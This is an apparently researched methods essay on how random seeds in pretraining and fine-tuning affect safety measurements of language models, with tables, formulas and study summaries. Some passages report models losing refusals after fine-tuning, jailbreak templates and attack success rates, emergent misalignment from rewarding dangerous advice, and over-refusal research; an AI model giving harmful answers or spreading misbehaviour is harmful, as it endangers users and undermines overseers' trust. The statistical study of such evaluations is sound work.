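The weakest part of the study is the judge, which often labeled refusals as compliance, so the absolute rates are not very reliable. By the judge's labels, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average. After checking against human labels, Chang and colleagues estimated the rate at 27.8%, with an interval from 23.0% to 32.4%.

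The effect of the pretraining run holds up better. Two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. By their labels, the correlation between models was 0.156 higher when the models came from the same pretraining run than when they came from different runs. By the judge's labels on the same answers, the difference was 0.203. Neither figure includes the noise correction. The interval around the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, which excludes zero, so the effect is not just an artifact of the judge's labels, though they may exaggerate it.

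### Running the same seed again

Chang and colleagues also measured how much a rerun with the same seed differs from the original. They repeated one of the 1-billion-parameter pretraining runs twice, with the original seed, identical initial weights and the text in the same order. They then fine-tuned each rerun with four fine-tuning seeds and compared the resulting models on the same prompts.

Models from these reruns had a corrected correlation of 0.844 with each other and with models from the original run. For the same recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814 and models from a single pretraining run at 0.985. Reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. The two reruns used the same kind of hardware and the same software and still correlated at only 0.851, so different equipment does not explain this.

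In a short test with three runs from one seed, nearly all of the 99 blocks of weights differed after the first training step, by a few parts in a million. After 100 steps, the difference had grown to about 2% of the size of the weights. By the end of a full run, the rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

Chang and colleagues also trained one model that shared only its initial weights with the original run and another that shared only the data order. Neither was detectably more similar to the original than a run that shared neither. All of these models are reruns of a single pretraining run, and the intervals account only for the choice of prompts, so other runs might behave a little differently.

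Training runs with the same seed diverge even when the models are the same size, so using one seed at every size does not work as a control. Other researchers also cannot recreate a model from its published seed, so a team that wants others to check its exact results has to release the weights.

### What happens in larger models

Of the four studies, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), used the largest models. They pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the design of Meta's Llama 2 on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the initial weights. They tested the models on 13 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

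The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. Madaan and colleagues note that this is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model's score, which reflects the limited number of questions. But a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it is fairer to compare the standard deviation with one standard error. The table shows this comparison for six of the tests, using standard errors calculated from the published intervals.

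| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Standard error from the questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

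On TriviaQA, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and two tests not in the table, the spread between runs is larger than the standard error. An error bar based only on the number of questions would leave out at least half of the variance here. On small tests such as COPA, the choice of questions adds more uncertainty than the seed does. The spread between runs can be smaller than the standard error because all ten models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score together.

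These figures are averages over training, and the spread stayed fairly constant while the scores improved. All ten runs saw the text in the same order, which might make the spread look too small. Chang and colleagues' reruns suggest this matters little, since a shared data order did not make their models more alike.

The spread of half a point, compared with 3.44 points for refusal at 1 billion parameters, does not show that larger models vary less, because the two numbers measure different things. The first comes from knowledge and reasoning tests on models without safety training. The second comes from refusals after safety training, where the fine-tuning seed adds its own variation. A small spread on one test does not guarantee a small spread on another, since the BERT study found steady accuracy but widely varying bias scores in the same models.

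Comparisons within a single study are safer, and they show no clear trend with model size. Van der Wal and colleagues report no change in kappa between 14 and 410 million parameters, though the only two runs with loss spikes were at the largest size. Chang and colleagues repeated their comparison for one recipe at smaller sizes. The correlation between models from different pretraining seeds was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. Runs might become slightly more similar as models grow, but there were only three pretraining runs at each size. Some of the smaller runs were also set up to train for much longer, so their learning rate may have been different at the checkpoint Chang and colleagues used.

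The claim that seed variance shrinks with model size is itself a scaling claim, and it is especially hard to test because a few runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half to more than six times the estimate with three runs, and from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten. Even with ten runs at each of two sizes, one standard deviation would have to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

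Nobody has done this for large models, mainly because it takes too much computation. Each of the 7-billion-parameter runs used 256 graphics processors for about 60 hours, or roughly 15,000 processor-hours. Chang and colleagues cite this figure as their reason for stopping at 1 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would need about ten times as much computation, and the developers of the most capable models also use far more text.

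Researchers have measured how much refusal and similar safety properties vary between pretraining runs at 1 billion parameters and below. The hypothetical team could use that value for its smallest model, but at 8, 30 and 70 billion it would be guessing. It can say so, and it can at least repeat the fine-tuning, which took about 30 processor-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model in Chang and colleagues' study, compared with about 745 for a single pretraining run.

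## How much fine-tuning runs differ when only the seed changes

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers have repeated it hundreds or thousands of times. The largest of these experiments used BERT and showed why runs differ. Newer safety studies use larger models but usually only three to five seeds.

### What repeated fine-tuning of BERT showed

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 340-million-parameter version of BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks. One seed set the random starting weights of the small final layer that turns BERT into a classifier, and another set the order of the training examples. The team tried every combination of 25 values for each seed on three tasks, and of 15 values for each on the fourth. On RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation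 of 6.9 points across all combinations. It was still 6.6 or 6.7 points when only one seed varied.

Fixing either the seed for the starting weights or the seed for the data order removed less than a tenth of the variance. It would have removed about half if the two seeds had separate effects that added up, so most of the spread came from particular combinations of starting weights and data order. Some runs also failed, doing no better than always giving the more common answer.

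The best runs were much better than average. On MRPC, a test of whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, the best of 625 runs beat the published scores of three newer models. A paper that reports only its best seed can therefore make an old model look better than newer ones.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned a smaller BERT 100 times on MNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. HANS, the test for shortcuts, includes pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", and the models' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so the fine-tuning seed alone can produce very different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Safety fine-tuning might likewise produce models that all refuse plain harmful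 requests but differ on disguised ones.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) studied why results vary across seeds, using 25 seeds per setting. In failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers shrank almost to nothing, so those layers barely learned. BERT's standard fine-tuning procedure left out bias correction, a part of the training algorithm that keeps the first steps small. Mosbach and colleagues restored it and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three. On CoLA, a grammar task scored by a correlation, these changes reduced the standard deviation across seeds from 25.6 to 1.8 points.

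They also tested the popular explanation that small datasets cause instability. With only 1,000 examples but the usual number of training steps, the spread was almost the same as with the full dataset. Even with the fix, runs that fitted the training data equally well differed on new examples, and the standard deviation on RTE was 2.7 points.

Under the old procedure, the spread across seeds on RTE was 4.5 points. The average accuracy was 50.9%, below the 53% that a model would get by always giving the more common answer. Most runs had probably failed in the same way, so the small spread doesn't show that training was reliable.

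Part of the spread between runs can also come from the test. Two equally good models may get different borderline questions right, and the one that looks better on this test may look worse on the next. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, estimates this part and subtracts it. Leaving out a small correction factor, the formula is

genuine variance between runs = variance of test scores − (sum of each question's variance across runs ÷ number of questions²)

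The correction subtracts the variance that the test scores would have if each run's mistakes on different questions were independent. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC. The standard deviation of the smaller model's scores fell from 0.80 points to 0.21 after the correction, while the larger model's fell only from 2.24 to 2.08. A longer test would therefore remove most of the smaller model's spread but hardly any of the larger one's. The larger BERT was the one prone to failed runs, which probably explains the difference. This result is a reason not to assume that larger models vary less.

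### Harmless data, harmful answers

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on safety in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, but they had usually run each experiment only once. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They removed safety-related questions and used 14,624 examples from each collection.

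They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with five seeds. Each run lasted five epochs, or full passes through the examples, and they saved a checkpoint after each epoch, for 100 in total. They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and an automated judge decided which requests the checkpoint had fulfilled. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled. They tested every checkpoint at temperature 0 and again at 0.7.

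Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, at both temperatures, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 or 0.82 at temperature 0.7, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

Some of the gap may come from sampling rather than training, because the model samples its answers at random at temperature 0.7. With 440 requests, this could give each score a standard error of up to 2 points. Across the 20 groups of five runs at this temperature, the widest range could have reached 7 or 8 points even if the runs in each group had produced identical models. The 9-point gap is larger than that, but it is a poor estimate of how much a typical setting depends on the seed because it is the widest of the 20 ranges.

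Every run at both model sizes became less safe, but the amount varied widely with the seed. This is enough to show that harmless fine-tuning can make these two models less safe. It isn't enough to support a scaling claim such as "fine-tuning damages small models more than large ones", which compares the amount of damage at each size. If the true difference between sizes is 5 points, one unlucky seed could reverse the measured difference.

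Variation between seeds can obscure even the direction of a small effect. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped considerably. Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher with only one run might have concluded otherwise.

A large effect was easier to see. Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the same questions, again with five seeds, left it far less harmful than fine-tuning it on the original answers. This suggests that the new content in the original answers, rather than the fine-tuning process itself, caused most of the increase in harmfulness.

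A result that holds across seeds for one model may also not hold for another. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca with five seeds, it became safer on average, though the scores varied widely. They suspect OpenAI adds safety measures during or after customers' fine-tuning, which outsiders cannot inspect.

### A 35-billion-parameter model

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a seed test on a much larger model, although the test measures task performance, not safety. The researchers taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and tested it on 1,000 questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token.

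One group of researchers spent several weeks comparing training data and schedules using single runs. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was wider than every effect they had measured, and they abandoned five conclusions they had already written down.

They used the standard deviation of 4.4 points to estimate how many runs they would have needed:

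runs per group = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 1.28 to 90% power. Detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds in each group. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. They could not do that many runs in either case.

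These figures are rough because, with three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Using those two values, the formula gives a range of 3 to about 400 seeds per group to detect the 6.3-point effect.

One effect was still statistically significant. Models trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6% over six runs, while models that then had a second training phase, with ordinary question-and-answer examples mixed in, averaged 66.7% over nine. The p-value was 0.0008, but the version of the training data also differed among these 15 runs. Comparing only runs that used the same version left few comparisons and gave a p-value of 0.125.

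The seed affected some measurements much more than others. In all three repeated runs, the model reasoned in Greek almost every time, and its typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. But the share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, and the run with 41% was also the one with the low accuracy. The hypothetical team should watch for a similar problem, because under its registration garbled answers count as not harmful, so a run that garbled 41% of its answers would look unusually safe.

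### Safety training and reinforcement learning

Several papers from 2026 repeat safety training with different seeds, and in some of them the seed matters little. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Mistral and Llama models on several tasks in a row, then measured how often attacks got past their safeguards. Across three seeds of plain fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 75.3% of the time on Mistral and 41.0% on Llama, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5 points. The main differences between plain fine-tuning and replay, which mixes in earlier training examples, were larger than the spread between seeds.

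*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) measured how strongly the behaviour of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model depends on the prompt template. Its training method cut this measure from 23.8 to 11.9, with standard deviations over three seeds of 2.4 and 1.0, respectively. The drop was about five times the larger standard deviation.

Running more seeds helps little if they don't vary the main source of randomness. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tests ways to stop models from refusing harmless requests, using five seeds for each method but the same data order in all five runs. In the BERT experiments, the randomly initialized final layer still produced most of the spread when the data order was fixed. But in a setup like that of Chang and colleagues, where the fine-tuning seed sets only the data order, five runs with the same order would differ only through hardware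 effects.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation. During training, the model samples its own answers at random, and the software adjusts the weights according to the reward for each one. Two runs therefore soon train on different answers.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward schemes, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. The table shows the "dependence gap", which measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning.

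| Seed | Accuracy reward | Faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

The faithfulness reward looks better with the first or second seed alone, and worse with the third. Each of the six results, including the negative one, is statistically significant relative to its own run's controls. But those tests cover only the six trained models, so they don't establish a difference between the reward schemes.

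O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found similar instability in a 120-billion-parameter model. They rewarded it for dangerous advice to test whether an extra training stage beforehand could stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other situations. Misbehaviour began at very different times in different runs. It spread in at least one run with all but one of the document collections they tried for the extra stage. In a related experiment that also rewarded the model for following instructions, it got steadily better at following them in every run. An average describes the instruction-following results well, but it hides differences in kind among the safety results.

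Seeds matter less in some reinforcement learning experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per condition, and the conditions ranked in the same order with every seed. The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. The paper takes this as a sign that smaller models are more sensitive. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because even if two models varied equally, one standard deviation would be at least twice the other about 40% of the time with three runs of each. The pattern is somewhat more convincing because the paper tested three conditions at each size.

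*SD-Search* (2026), a paper on models that use a search engine, reports standard deviations over five seeds of 0.7 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.8 for reinforcement learning. It describes fine-tuning as slightly more stable, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

### What more fine-tuning seeds can and cannot replace

Suppose the hypothetical team fine-tunes each of its pretrained models five times and averages the scores. Pretraining runs in its invented example have a standard deviation of 3.2 points and fine-tuning runs have one of 2.4. With no evaluation noise, the variance of a five-run average around the size effect is

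3.2² + (2.4² ÷ 5) = 11.4

The standard error is therefore about 3.4 points, compared with 4 points for a single run. Even a thousand fine-tuning runs would not bring it below 3.2 points, because they all share the same pretraining run.

The team's five scores at each size show only the variation from fine-tuning, so the team cannot see the rest in its own data. The usual formula gives each size's average a standard error of 2.4 ÷ √5, or about 1.1 points. A 9-point gap between the smallest and largest model then appears to be almost six times the standard error of the difference, when it is really less than two. The extra runs improve the estimate slightly but make it look far more precise than it is.

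The measurements of Chang and colleagues lead to a similar conclusion. Fine-tuning seeds accounted for 19% of the variance. Averaging over unlimited fine-tuning seeds would have removed that share, but would have reduced a single model's standard error only from 3.44 points to about 2.7. They also looked for the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates, which are standard wordings that attackers wrap around a harmful request. The same template was best for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, compared with 27% when the pretraining seed differed.

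In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 human-like biases in reasoning. The fine-tuning seed made only a small difference, and models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. But the two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, differ in design and training data, so the experiment does not show what a new pretraining seed would change.

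Training stages between pretraining and the final fine-tuning need repeating too. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the extra training stage of their 120-billion-parameter model with an equally large fresh sample of documents. Averaged over five fine-tuning datasets, the original model gave risky advice 21% of the time and the retrained model 26%. This is only one comparison, and the documents changed as well, but repeating only the last stage with new seeds would not have revealed the difference.

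Varying only the fine-tuning seed is enough when the claim is about particular base models. For example, a company that has chosen its base model may only want to know which of two safety training methods works better on it. Both methods start from the same weights, so the comparison is paired, as in the BERT study's test of swapped pronouns. The result may not hold for another base model. The table gives the number of runs needed for several kinds of claim.

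| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This fine-tuned checkpoint refuses more often than that one | No training; only the evaluation |
| Fine-tuning this 8-billion model on these examples weakens its refusals | Fine-tuning |
| Method A preserves this model's refusals better than method B | Fine-tuning, with both methods |
| Among these released base models, the larger ones lose less safety in fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, at every size |
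| This training recipe produces safer models as size increases | Pretraining and fine-tuning, at every size |

Developers usually release only one pretraining run at each size, so outside researchers can rarely support the last claim, but they can often pay for the runs needed to support the fourth. The hypothetical team registered a claim about the recipe. If it can pay only for new fine-tuning runs, it should change the registered claim to cover "these pretrained models, fine-tuned in this way" before it collects the new scores.

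## When runs split into two groups

The additive model works best when the runs of one recipe scatter around a single average. Some of the fine-tuned BERT models instead split into two groups, one that learned the task and one that did no better than always giving the more common answer. Statisticians call this distribution bimodal because a chart of how many runs got each score has two peaks, or modes.

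Suppose the hypothetical team fine-tunes its 8-billion-parameter model ten times on flawed data. Seven of the models misbehave in 2% of their answers and three misbehave in 42%. The mean is 14% and the standard deviation is about 19 points. But none of the models has a rate near 14%, and a range of two standard deviations around the mean runs from −25% to 53%, which includes impossible negative rates.

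If a share p of runs scores a and the rest score b, then over very many runs

mean = b + p(a − b)

standard deviation = |a − b| × √(p(1 − p))

The standard deviation is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. If p rises from 0.5 in a small model to 0.9 in a large one, the standard deviation falls by 40%, even though the behaviour within each group is unchanged. A reader who saw only the error bars might conclude that larger models train more consistently.

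A team that trains only a few runs can also miss the split. If 30% of runs end up in the high group, three runs will all end up in the low group 34% of the time. The team would then report a rate of 2% with almost no variation between seeds.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough models to see both groups clearly. Most of their models were small and learned a single task. In the counting task, a model given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it adds numbers written with their digits in reverse order. The test examples were longer than the training examples. At each size, they trained models from 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition. They varied size by changing either the number of layers or their width.

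At some sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded. As the addition models grew, the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually. Depending on the seeds, some plots with one run per size therefore showed a fairly steady climb and others a sudden jump, although the recipes were the same.

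When Zhao and colleagues made four-layer models wider, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. They counted a run as successful if it had at least 50% accuracy. Among successful runs, average accuracy rose with width throughout. The dip in the overall average came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

In an invented example, 80% of runs at one width succeed, with an average accuracy of 70%, and failed runs average 5%. The overall average is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 5 = 57%. At a larger width, only half the runs succeed, but those average 90%, while failed runs still average 5%. The overall average is then 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 5 = 47.5%. Average accuracy across all runs falls with size, even though successful runs become more accurate.

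Zhao and colleagues also tested a harder case, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Pretraining these from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they gave the final attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then continued pretraining on web text mixed with practice questions for the general-knowledge test MMLU. They used 80 seeds for the smaller model and 20 per data mixture for the larger one.

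When practice questions made up 10% of the text, the smaller model's MMLU results fell into separate clusters. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001. The models' loss on the pretraining text had one peak across the 80 seeds, so a developer who tracked only loss would not have noticed the split.

An experiment on grammar is probably closer to safety training. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. The correct English rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Only new sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" show which rule a model has learned. When models were trained on one data mixture with 80 seeds per size, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on such sentences. With six layers, most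 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

Safety training may leave a similar ambiguity. A model that refuses requests containing alarming words could do as well on the training examples as one that refuses harmful requests. The seed might determine which rule a model learns. This is a guess, but the wide spread of BERT scores on HANS, the test for shortcuts, is consistent with it.

### One run at each of three sizes

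Suppose the probability that a recipe produces a property rises in equal steps, from 0.2 at a small size to 0.5 at a medium size and 0.8 at a large one. A team trains one model per size, and each model either has the property or lacks it. The chance of seeing it only in the largest model is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probabilities of the other seven patterns can be calculated the same way.

| Small | Medium | Large | Probability | What the plot shows |
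|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 32% | jump |
| no | yes | yes | 32% | jump |
| no | no | no | 8% | no change |
| yes | yes | yes | 8% | no change |
| no | yes | no | 8% | reversal |
| yes | no | yes | 8% | reversal |
| yes | no | no | 2% | reversal |
| yes | yes | no | 2% | reversal |

The plot shows a clean jump from failure to success 64% of the time. It shows a reversal, in which a larger model lacks a property that a smaller one had, 20% of the time. It can never show the steady rise, because each dot is either at the top or at the bottom.

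The jump is also equally likely to appear at either step. If two teams use these recipes and both see a clean jump, they will disagree half the time about the size at which the property appears. Even with ten runs at each size, the observed shares would rise at both steps only 78% of the time.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Researchers had argued about such jumps for years before anyone repeated the training runs on this scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose well above chance. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. If dangerous abilities appear this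 way, tests on small models will give no warning of them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates the jumps. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability q, and the errors are independent. Then the chance of a fully correct answer is

accuracy = q^L

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the probability of getting each one right rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 across three model sizes. Accuracy on the whole answer rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough, even though the expected number of wrong tokens falls fairly steadily, from 4 to 2 to 0.5.

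Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two measures that give no partial credit.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement, but they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps because jumps also appeared on classification tasks. Partial credit can also mislead. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that a model which answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

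Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence against a pure scoring effect in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through pretraining. MMLU accuracy stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point.

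None of these studies could separate the effect of model size from chance variation between training runs. Each point in the plots that Wei and colleagues collected is a separate model. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the outputs of existing models, and Du and colleagues had one run for each of their three large models.

The repeated runs support part of each position. Zhao and colleagues found that the two groups remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures such as loss. On MMLU, they also found clusters among weak models that were visible in loss but not in accuracy. So the difference between a successful and a failed run is real, as the defenders of emergence would expect. Some tasks also require a minimum model size. Single-layer models could count almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, but every seed failed on longer sequences.

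However, the split begins well below the size at which most runs succeed, and from there the chance of success changes gradually with size. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that a sharp curve can come from how researchers summarise the data. Here the sharp curve comes from the small number of runs, and a smoother metric doesn't fix that.

Du and colleagues' results fit this account less well. Their three large models reached the MMLU threshold at about the same loss and then followed nearly the same curve, which would be surprising if success depended mostly on the seed. The split in Zhao and colleagues' runs may be partly due to their unusual procedure of replacing part of a trained model. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs don't resolve the question, because their MMLU scores were close to chance.

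*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. The seed experiment shows that luck can produce such a curve and that only repeated training could rule luck out. It does not show that luck produced the jumps in GPT-3 or LaMDA.

### From toy tasks to safety properties

Counting and addition are toy tasks, and the models that learned them are tiny by current standards. The Qwen2.5 runs used real language models, but all the seeds for one model shared most of their starting weights. The shared weights could make the runs more similar than ordinary pretraining runs, or the damage from replacing two parts could make them less stable.

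In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by testing the 50 public Pythia pretraining runs, ten at each size. In one task, a model sees a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to predict the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

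In the training run that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the correct number stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, changed at the same time. Copying the new patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump reproduced most of the ability. This is good evidence that something inside the model had changed suddenly.

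The share of successful runs also depends on when training stops. A run that would have learned the task a little later counts as a failure, so a difference in this share between model sizes may partly be a difference in learning speed.

These tasks are still elementary, and no model had more than 410 million parameters. A larger model can still fail some of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) used five of the 410-million-parameter runs to study how models represent information, and one of those runs never learned to complete sentences like "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a key to" with the right name.

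All of this evidence concerns capabilities. Average safety scores may be distributed differently, because each one combines results from hundreds of prompts. These averages split into two groups across runs only when a run tends to succeed or fail on many prompts together.

Emergent misalignment could plausibly split runs into two groups, because it consists of bad behaviour spreading from one narrow task to many others. In O'Brien and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, this spread began at very different times in different runs. But most studies could not detect two groups. For example, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of model and dataset with only one fine-tuning seed each, and its error bars cover only the evaluation data.

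### What zero occurrences prove

Papers sometimes report that a behaviour never appeared below a certain size. If each run has probability p of showing it, the chance that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the property | 95% upper bound on its probability |
|---|---|
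| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

After three clean runs, the recipe could still produce the behaviour more than half the time. After ten, it could still do so in a quarter of runs. Software that calculates a two-sided 95% interval will give higher upper limits, 71% and 31%, because it reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.

When every run has the property, the same formula can be reversed to give a lower bound on the success probability. All ten runs succeeded in the number-repeating task at 160 million parameters, so the lower bound there is 74%.

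Suppose that none of three small models misbehaves and all three large ones do. Even this complete split has a two-sided p-value of 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to distribute three misbehaving models among six put all three at the same size.

These bounds apply only to the parts of training that the team repeated. If all ten clean runs were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the 26% bound applies only to other fine-tuning runs from that model.

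### What to report

When runs split into two groups, a paper should report three figures for each model size: the share of runs with the property, a confidence interval for that share, and the mean score among those runs. For the ten fine-tuning runs at the start of this section, the team would write that three of ten models became misaligned, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%, and that those three misbehaved in 42% of their answers on average. The team should also report the 2% average for the other seven so that readers can calculate the overall mean.

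The team has to define "misaligned" before it sees the scores, for example as misbehaviour in more than 20% of answers. The cutoff affects the mean score of the misaligned runs as well as their share. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful at 50% accuracy, so their average for successful runs could not fall below 50%. If the scores are spread continuously, with many runs near the cutoff, splitting them loses information, and an ordinary mean and standard deviation describe them better.

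With three or five runs, a dip test has little chance of detecting two groups, so readers need to see the individual results. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment after reinforcement learning, gives each run one score and plots it as a dot next to the average for its condition. With four or five runs per condition, the dots take up almost no space, and readers can see whether any run is near the average.

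## Putting error bars on each model size and choosing the number of runs

When the runs of one recipe scatter around a single average, an error bar can show how precisely a study has measured that average. It should include variation from everything that would change if another team repeated the study, namely the pretraining run, the fine-tuning run and the evaluation. Many papers show only the variation from the evaluation, because one checkpoint is enough to calculate it.

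### Noise in the evaluation

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a single checkpoint's answers vary. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures, but the share was still 13% to 24% at a fixed temperature of 1.0 and 5% to 12% at temperature zero.

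Using three labels makes the models look less stable than a yes-or-no score would. The average share of unstable requests fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal. The judge also added noise. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently.

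This instability matters a lot for a claim about particular requests but much less for an average. Suppose that the model gives a harmful answer half the time on 125 of the hypothetical team's 500 requests, and always handles the rest the same way. The number of harmful answers among those 125 has a standard deviation of √(125 × 0.25), or 5.6, which is 1.1% of 500. Larsen recommends between one and ten answers per request, depending on the temperature, to label each request correctly. A team that only wants the average rate gains less from extra answers.

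The choice of requests adds further uncertainty. If the requests are independent, the usual standard error of a percentage covers both this and the sampled answers:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ number of prompts)

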